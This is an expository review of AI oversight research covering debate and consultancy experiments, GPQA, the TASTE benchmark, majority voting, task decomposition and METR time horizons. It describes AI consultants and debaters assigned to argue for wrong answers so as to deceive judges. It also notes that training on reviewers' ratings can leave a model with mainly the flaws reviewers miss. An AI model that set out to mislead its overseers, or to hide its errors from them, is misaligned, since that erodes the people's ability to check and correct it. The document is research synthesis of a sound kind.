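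In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Each debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of the story per turn, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round. The researchers chose questions that most readers had got wrong in 45 seconds and all readers had got right without a time limit, and dropped those that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Before seeing any arguments, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they had almost no basis for choosing an answer.

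Judges were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% after human consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no reliable difference. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, while human consultants with the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. The researchers introduced consultancy and the AI debaters only towards the end of data collection, so the participants and the amount of practice they had differed somewhat between conditions.

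*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models for all the debaters and both humans and AIs as judges. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story under debate and marked those that matched. The AI judges lacked the story but were "otherwise as capable", so they differed from the debaters only in the information they had.

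| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Upper reference score | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 63% |

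The estimate that debate recovered 97% of the gap is probably too high. The top of the gap is the score of readers who had the story but answered a broader set of questions, including some that not all readers had got right. If people with the story would have scored 95% on the experiment's questions, debate recovered 80% of the gap. Human judges scored 60% without help, which also suggests that the wording of some questions revealed the answer.

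### Finding the evidence and weighing it

A judge who has not read the story can do well after a debate because the debaters showed her the decisive passage, or because she weighed their arguments well. Experiments with hidden text don't separate these two explanations, but several results suggest the first. In the early studies, excerpts helped judges but arguments did not. Kenton and colleagues note a similar pattern in Khan and colleagues' data, where quotations alone seem to have helped judges more than quotations with arguments. Neither group found that three rounds of debate worked better than one, so the opening statements may have contained most of what the judges needed.

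Kenton and colleagues compared tasks where only the debaters could read an article with tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On the hidden-article tasks, every AI judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering without help. But all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

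When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate lost most of its advantage. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged its own copies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take such weaker results as a sign that some of the gains with hidden text come from retrieving evidence. Part of the contrast may also arise because a judge who can see the whole question may already answer it correctly, leaving less room for improvement.

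But retrieval depends on more than how much text the judge sees. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate. In 52% of the wrong judgements after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Much of the opponent's value therefore came from revealing the passage that the other side had left out. Judges still had to recognise its importance, and they sometimes didn't. In 38% of the wrong judgements after debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater.

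There is a good case for using hidden text as a stand-in for missing expertise. People who oversee advanced AI systems will often face more code, records or scientific literature than they can read, and will need someone to show them the relevant parts. Michael and colleagues find it promising that judges did so well after seeing so little of the story. The method is also one of the few that provide both trustworthy reference answers, since ordinary readers with enough time agree on them, and judges who start close to chance.

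Withholding information from the judge is a poor way to simulate tasks where the difficulty lies in understanding the evidence. Once a debater has quoted the decisive lines of a story, the judge can read them as well as the debater can, and software guarantees that the quotes are genuine. But a layperson shown the spectrum that settles a chemistry question still can't interpret it. Kenton and colleagues doubt that overseers of more capable systems will have anything like the quotation checker. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear how their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

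### Unfamiliar subjects with nothing hidden

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on unfamiliar subjects rather than withheld text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no source text to quote, and no software checked their claims.

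Each subject also had a true general belief and a false one. For example, one true belief was that humans have developed supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that they have not. Someone who holds the false belief will tend to accept that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, and to reject the true statement that it banned such flights. Participants chose between the two general beliefs, then between the two specific statements, and chose between the specific statements again after reading the debate. The researchers therefore have a record of unaided answers, which Bowman and colleagues' experiment lacked.

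The researchers wanted about half of the participants to start with the true general belief and half with the false one, so when recruitment was uneven they removed people at random from the larger group. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific and report 507 judgements after exclusions, although the groups in the results tables add up to 493. The main debate condition had 92 participants and the consultancy condition had 80. The others answered about a different statement after the debate, or went on to discuss it in a group.

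In the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people changed a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the opposite. The p-value is 0.028 after a correction for the number of tests. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Sixteen people corrected a wrong answer, and eighteen gave up a right one.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% was worse than guessing because of people's prior beliefs. People with the true general belief got 62% of the specific questions right, and people with the false belief got 20%. The second group leaned toward the wrong answer, whether confidently or not, while a judge without the story is merely uninformed. The overall average reflects the proportions of the two groups that the researchers aimed for. If three people had held the true belief for every one who held the false belief, the same results would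 have given a starting accuracy of 51% and a final accuracy of 64%.

Because the group started below chance, a significant improvement does not mean that the judges became reliable. If the debate had made everyone answer at random, average accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right. Random guessing would produce 46 correct answers on average, and would differ from that by seven or more about 17% of the time. Among people with the false belief, accuracy rose to 44%, still below chance.

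Random answering can't be the whole explanation, because people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up only 11% of their right ones. With consultancy, they corrected 41% and gave up 44%, so they changed their minds often, but no more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

Two other groups read debates under the same conditions before they began their discussions. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group of 127 people and from 50% to 54% in another of 105, but neither change was significant after correction. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points. This is smaller than the 16-point gain in the main condition, but it is based on 324 people, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance. The main condition's low starting score was probably partly bad luck, which made its improvement look larger.

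Even so, 59% is far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached in the hidden-story debates. The gap is equally large for consultancy, where accuracy was 49%, compared with 74% and 78% in the hidden-story studies. One likely reason is that a consultant who must support its case with genuine quotations gives the judge some real evidence to weigh, even when it is defending the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues' participants had only assertions to compare and were told not to look anything up. They also judged only one debate each, while the earlier judges had practice and Khan and colleagues had selected their judges.

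### Whether debate beat consultancy

Debate and consultancy are harder to compare because people in the consultancy condition were 10 points more accurate before they received any help. A significant change in one condition but not the other does not prove that the conditions differ. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.75% with consultancy, a 9-point difference that chance alone could easily produce in groups of this size (p is about 0.25). The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 36 points before any correction for multiple tests. Whether debate clearly beat consultancy therefore depends on whether one compares final scores or improvements.

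The mix of true and false beliefs in each condition explains little of the difference in starting accuracy. The debate condition had 47 people with the true belief and 45 with the false one, while the consultancy condition had 48 and 32. With the debate condition's proportions, the consultancy condition's starting accuracy would fall only from 51% to 49%. Most of the remaining difference comes from people with the false belief, who got 38% of the specific questions right before consultancy and 20% before debate.

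Among people with the true belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% after debate and fell from 60% to 58% after consultancy. Because the two groups started almost equal, this is the fairest comparison in the data, and it favours debate. But the changes are small, with a net gain of four people after debate and a net loss of one after consultancy.

### AI judges who already knew most of the answers

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Those from the large companies answered most of the questions correctly before the debates, presumably because of their training data. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates (p = 0.044), while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Starting accuracy directly measures how hard questions are for a given judge, and by this measure, these were hard for the people and fairly easy for both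 models.

A judge who starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points and has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Comparing average accuracy before and after the debate therefore puts AI judges at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison uses the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers given up, both of which can be calculated from the paper's figures. The AI judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

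| Judge | Before | After | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate condition | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
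| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers at about the same rate as people. It lost accuracy overall because it started with many more right answers and corrected fewer of its mistakes. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did.

Debate raises a judge's accuracy only if the corrected answers outnumber the abandoned ones, which happens when

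starting accuracy < share corrected / (share corrected + share given up)

The threshold is 77% for people in the main condition, 63% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for GPT-5.2. If people had started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85.3% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at people's 41.3%, its accuracy would have risen to about 47%. Including all three groups of people who read debates lowers the human threshold to 69%.

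These calculations assume that a judge's rates would stay the same at a different starting accuracy, which is doubtful. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong may be unusually hard to correct. Some may also have faulty reference answers, since the researchers wrote the statements and no subject experts checked them. One supposedly true general belief is that 3D printing technologies "have enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a well-informed judge could reasonably dispute. The counts are also small, with only 28 wrong answers for Claude Sonnet 4 to correct. Still, the calculations show that starting accuracy alone can turn a gain into a loss.

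### Giving AI judges a false belief

The researchers instructed the AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief, to bring them closer to the human participants' starting point. This lowered the starting accuracy of the five models in the table to between 50% and 54%, similar to that of the people. After the debates, accuracy rose significantly for two models, from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. These gains were about as large as that of the three human groups combined. The other three models changed by less than two points.

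Telling a model to hold a false belief is a questionable way to study how it would act if it really held one. The model presumably still has the correct information, and the researchers told it both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A judge that keeps its wrong answer may be giving more weight to the first instruction. GPT-5.2 corrected many of its own mistakes, but when the researchers assigned it the false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debates. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that such results may reflect how models follow instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

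The researchers also suggest that the contrast with Khan and colleagues' AI judges may arise because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up a belief. This explanation fits the hidden-text results but not the results for human participants with false beliefs, who improved the most, although they also had the most room to improve.

The word "weaker" in the paper's title describes some of the AI judges better than others. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, outscored all of them on general benchmarks, but the researchers concede that its lead over the large companies' models was narrow. Three small open models were much weaker, and debate didn't help any of them. When the judges had no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68% to 59%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%, though only Gemma's decline was significant.

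Much of this decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. These models tended to side with whichever debater they read first, which would lower their accuracy on easy questions as well as hard ones.

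## Experts as the standard: graduate science questions and research proposals

No subject expert checked the reference answers in Carro and colleagues' debates. Researchers can guard against faulty reference answers by testing each question on experts and capable non-experts, then keeping the questions that only the experts answer correctly. The experts' success suggests that a question has a right answer, which people without the training seem unable to find. This defines "hard" as a difference between two overseers, which suits sandwiching because sandwiching needs both groups anyway.

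### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, *GPQA* (2023), which has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions. One expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a second expert answered the revised version. Then three non-experts, who had similar training in a different field, tried it. They could search the web freely but not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts were right and the non-experts were wrong.

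Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%. After correction for guessing, experts knew 53% of the answers and non-experts 12%. The experts' uncorrected score rises to 74% if we leave out errors they recognised in hindsight as clear mistakes. In the remaining quarter, either the question was faulty or it fell outside the expert's knowledge; someone who studies stars, for example, may know little about semiconductors. The answer key can still be more reliable than any single expert, because the question writer started from a known answer and gave an explanation that other experts could examine.

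Rein and colleagues made the questions for oversight research. They expected people to want AI help with unanswered scientific questions, where even skilled supervisors would struggle to check the output. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 39%, well below the experts.

Most later work uses GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because the experts agreed with the answer and at most one of the three non-experts found it. Non-experts scored about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The selection alone explains this low score, so it doesn't show that the wrong options misled them. If all three non-experts had guessed at random on every question, they would have averaged 17% on the questions selected this way. A new group of non-experts would probably do better than 22%. Selection also raised the experts' score on Diamond, which was about 81%. When OpenAI recruited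 experts with doctorates in 2024, they scored about 70%.

### After the models passed the experts

OpenAI recruited those experts to compare them with its o1 model, which scored 78%. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 93.18%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures, because Anthropic's safeguards block many science questions. The higher figure matters more for oversight, because an overseer can see that a model has refused but may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

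The questions are still just as hard for a non-expert working alone, but the model is now more reliable than the experts who were supposed to set the standard, so they can no longer serve as the top layer of the sandwich. If we measure how much of the gap between the non-experts' 22% and the experts' 81% is recovered, someone who copies every answer from a model that scores 93% recovers about 120% of it without doing any oversight.

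The answer key is still usable, so an experimenter can set the upper reference score at 100%. But the model gets only 13 or 14 of the 198 questions wrong, and an overseer can improve on its score only by correcting those. An overseer who corrected two-thirds of these errors but also overruled 5% of the model's right answers would score slightly below the model. Mistakes in the key also matter more. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, six of its apparent errors would actually be right answers.

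Experimenters can work around this by having the non-expert supervise a weaker model, or by telling a strong one to defend wrong answers, as in consultancy. In any case, they need to measure the non-expert's own score again, because web access now includes AI help. Rein and colleagues' non-experts had web access in 2023 without AI assistants, but search engines in 2026 put AI-written answers above the search results.

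### Research proposals without an answer key

Unlike the answer to a chemistry question, the choice of which research to pursue depends on people's opinions. Companies would like AI systems to help with that choice as well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as reference answers.

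Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. The model produced most of these questions by reading real proposals for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic and working out what question might have motivated each one. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They rated their confidence, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

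Baig and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected more than personal taste by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
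| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. It seems to have helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers felt strongly confident afterwards. In the others, experienced researchers agreed with outsiders no more often than by chance, so their preferences could not serve as reference answers.

The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the reference answer. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

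The 77% estimate of human accuracy comes from researchers' scores for the proposals, not from people taking the test. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each one at random from the researchers outside the original discussion. The proposal with the better score matched the reference answer 77% of the time over 85 pairs, leaving out ties. The announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also gives a more conventional estimate of 83%, based on 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

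Models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, and its score rose with the amount of reasoning it was allowed, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test could barely distinguish the best model from guessing and could not distinguish the others from guessing at all. Later models, including Claude Opus 5, scored lower than Fable 5.

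A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The standard is therefore an expert's judgement of a proposal after about ten minutes, about a third of the time GPQA's non-experts spent on one multiple-choice question.

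### Accuracy against an opinion

A score of 60% on TASTE means that the model agreed with one confident researcher on 60% of the pairs. We have to assume how often the researcher was right to estimate how often the model was. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers judge independently with the same chance of being right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77.

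On these assumptions, a perfect judge would score only 87% on the test, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

The equation also has a second solution, in which each researcher is right only 13% of the time, because two people who are each wrong 87% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 87% of the time. It's hard to believe that safety researchers are that inaccurate, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. If their mistakes have a common source, such as a fashionable method that everyone overrates, agreement could rise as accuracy falls.

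The recorded discussions give some idea of why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of the two had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these errors. In 23%, they expected different answers to a factual question that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no fact about who was right.

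Researchers don't need expert opinion as the reference when experiments can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models plan experiments on eight AI research problems and had a fixed AI programmer carry them out. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models thus beat experts when scored on experimental results, but do worse when scored against experts' preferences. However, the two tests measure different skills, because Sherburn gave every participant the research problem, and a large part of judging a proposal is deciding which problems are worth working on.

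*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The published work reflects the choices of many more researchers than the ten in TASTE, but it still partly reflects opinion, since a good idea that nobody took up would count against the model.

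### Tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed

Bowkis and colleagues focus on tasks where expert opinion is unreliable. They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, are still easy to supervise, and models have learned to write well from people's ratings. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

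By this classification, a GPQA question is crisp, no matter how hard non-experts find it. Judging a research proposal is fuzzy. Low agreement among researchers shows that the task is difficult, but not that their judgement is systematically flawed, because they could be guessing.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate systematic error among experts with the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travels through. If someone had used those physicists' opinions as reference answers, a judge who doubted the aether would have scored badly. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI safety cannot rely on such corrections, because people might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

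Their two main examples are judgements made in such an assessment. One is deciding what a test result implies about how a system will behave in use. At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers measured the agents' success with public benchmarks, so nobody had to judge the methods by inspection. But someone still has to judge whether a lower score on a deception benchmark means a model will be honest elsewhere.

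The other example is combining evidence. If ten papers each double the odds that a system is safe, and they are independent, together they raise even odds to about 1,000 to 1. If all ten rest on the same evidence, they raise the odds only to 2 to 1. An assessor who doesn't notice the shared evidence will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct.

Training can make systematic errors more common. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of every 100 flawed answers. If developers then train the model on the reviewers' ratings, it learns to avoid the kinds of flaws they catch, and most of the remaining flaws will be the kinds they miss. The reviewers will then miss well over 20% of flawed answers, although their ability hasn't changed. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same people will supervise the trained model.

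### Eleven judges and a majority vote

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic, and the difference matters more as a panel grows. The table shows how often the majority is right when judges choose independently between two answers.

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

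With 11 judges, the majority is right if at least six of them are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, an average of 6.6 votes are correct and the majority is usually right, but if each is right 40% of the time, the average falls to 4.4 and the majority is usually wrong. Adding judges reduces random variation in the share of correct votes, so the majority becomes more likely to choose whichever answer people tend to prefer.

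Knowing how often individual judges err isn't enough to predict whether a majority vote will help or hurt. If every judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question in a set, a panel of 11 scores 75%. In a second set, every judge has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Individuals again average 60%, but the panel scores 54%, because it is almost always right on the first half and right on only 8% of the second.

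Finding out whether a question is misleading requires a trustworthy reference answer and several judgements of the question from similar overseers. GPQA's three non-experts per question are too few. If they guess blindly, all three are wrong 42% of the time, so three wrong answers are weak evidence that a question is misleading.

Claude Fable 5's results on TASTE may contain a systematic error of this kind. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would produce a score that low less than 2% of the time, though the pairs are not fully independent because some share a proposal. Baig and colleagues found a likely cause, which is that models judging such pairs gave too much weight to how well a proposal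 answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, whereas polling the same model 11 times would not have removed the bias.

The calculations for 11 judges also assume that judges err independently on the same question. Real judges have read the same textbooks and fall for the same arguments. Suppose that half the time all 11 follow a shared hunch, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise judge independently. The panel's accuracy falls from 75% to 68%, and even an unlimited number of judges could not raise it above 80%. The vote of four in the 2022 sandwiching experiment also gained less than a vote of independent judges would have.

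Shared errors also reduce the harm that voting does when judges are usually wrong. With the same half-and-half mixture, judges who are right 40% of the time form a panel that is right 32% of the time instead of 25%. If all the judges always follow the same hunch, the panel is only as accurate as one judge. Bowkis and colleagues note that shared errors are a particular concern with AI judges, because copies of a model share weights and training data. Eleven copies may therefore provide little more information than one.

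### Breaking a task into parts

If people can't judge a task reliably as a whole, they may be able to judge its parts. Debate and several other oversight protocols rely on this idea. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still need fuzzy judgement. For instance, someone assessing whether an AI system is scheming has to decide how relevant a particular experiment on a different model is. They still consider breaking a task into parts useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

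How much easier the parts must be depends on how the judgements combine. Suppose a verdict is correct only if the overseer judges all five parts correctly, and her errors are independent. If she is right about each part 90% of the time, she gets all five right 59% of the time. An overseer who could already judge the whole task correctly 60% of the time would gain no accuracy by splitting it up.

Decomposition is more promising when it turns a systematic error into several random ones. Suppose people judge a task correctly only 40% of the time but judge each of its five parts correctly 80% of the time. A person working alone does worse with the parts, getting all five right 33% of the time. A majority vote of 11 independent judges lowers accuracy on the whole task to 25%, but it is right about each part 99% of the time and about all five 94% of the time. Voting helps with the parts because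 people are more often right than wrong about each one.

Debate could reduce the work further, because the judge has to assess only the step where the opposing debater says the argument fails. This works only if the debater finds the flaw and the argument depends on that step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. A panel could judge every piece correctly and still reach an overconfident verdict by treating them as independent.

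They consider it an open question whether the parts of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole. They suggest studying this on tasks that experts can supervise and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. The experts' judgement must be sound on those tasks, or the experiment will reward non-experts for learning to make the same mistakes. They also suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended, which avoids this risk because the eventual results supply the answers.

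## Expert time: measuring tasks by how long people take

Experts can record how long a piece of research took even when they disagree about its quality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on this idea. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then work out the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon isn't direct evidence of how hard a model is to supervise, because in METR's original experiment a program scored every answer and no person had to judge the models' work.

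### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

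METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Its own staff did the tasks that take less than a minute, and outside contractors did most of the longer ones. The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the length itself. For seven research-engineering tasks, it fixed the time at eight hours and used people's average score as the pass mark.

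Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty, plus a separate slope for each model.

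OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, it was about 22 minutes. The odds of success at that length are 4 to 1, so β = log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86. The 50% horizon and β determine the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
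|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 34% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

Every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a horizon of nearly two hours can therefore still fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

### The attempts that failed

On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed attempts when measuring how long tasks take, partly because many seemed to have failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or quitting when another task looked more profitable.

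Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one finishes in eight, and the other two give up. METR's method rates the task at four hours, the geometric mean of two and eight. If the two who gave up would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four people would be eight hours.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where fewer than half of the human attempts often succeeded. It makes models look less capable than they are, because a model that completes an eight-hour task might get credit for only a four-hour one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis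 did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the doubling rate could be wrong too.

The failures matter even more if the people being timed will serve as overseers. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for their contractors, using the same method as for models, and got about an hour and a half. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. Still, an eight-hour rating is based only on the people who finished the task, and a contractor who tried to check a model's answer by redoing the task might well fail. Averaging only the successful times leaves out this risk, which an error rate would have shown.

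### Five minutes or ninety

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. For a few real requests to change METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors took with how long the code's maintainers took. The maintainers also scored the results as they would in an ordinary code review, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as is.

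| Change | Maintainer | Contractor | Average score of OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Half of a request that METR split in two | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes (scored only 0.25) | 0 |

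Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The models' success rates roughly matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

But the changes in the first three rows took maintainers about equally long, and the same was true for contractors, while o1 did well on two of them and failed the other every time. Neither group's times would have identified the comments as the difficult change. Four changes are too few to establish much, but Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible reason for the mismatch. Contractors lost time because they didn't know the tools and techniques used in the code, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the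 wider context of a real project. A contractor can therefore be slow on a task for a different reason than a model fails it.

The difference between the two groups also makes it unclear what "a ninety-minute task" means for oversight. The maintainer is the natural overseer of a change to a codebase, and the same task takes her five minutes.

### Long because it is tedious

A task can take a long time without being difficult at any point. METR tries to exclude the most obvious cases from its measure. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A true multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem and understanding it requires knowing what came before.

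This rule can't remove tedium from within a task. If a job has 100 simple steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Another job might take a person just as long but depend on one insight, which the model has 37% of the time. The two jobs would look identical on METR's curve. An overseer could divide the first among ten colleagues and have each check ten steps, but there may be no such way to divide the second.

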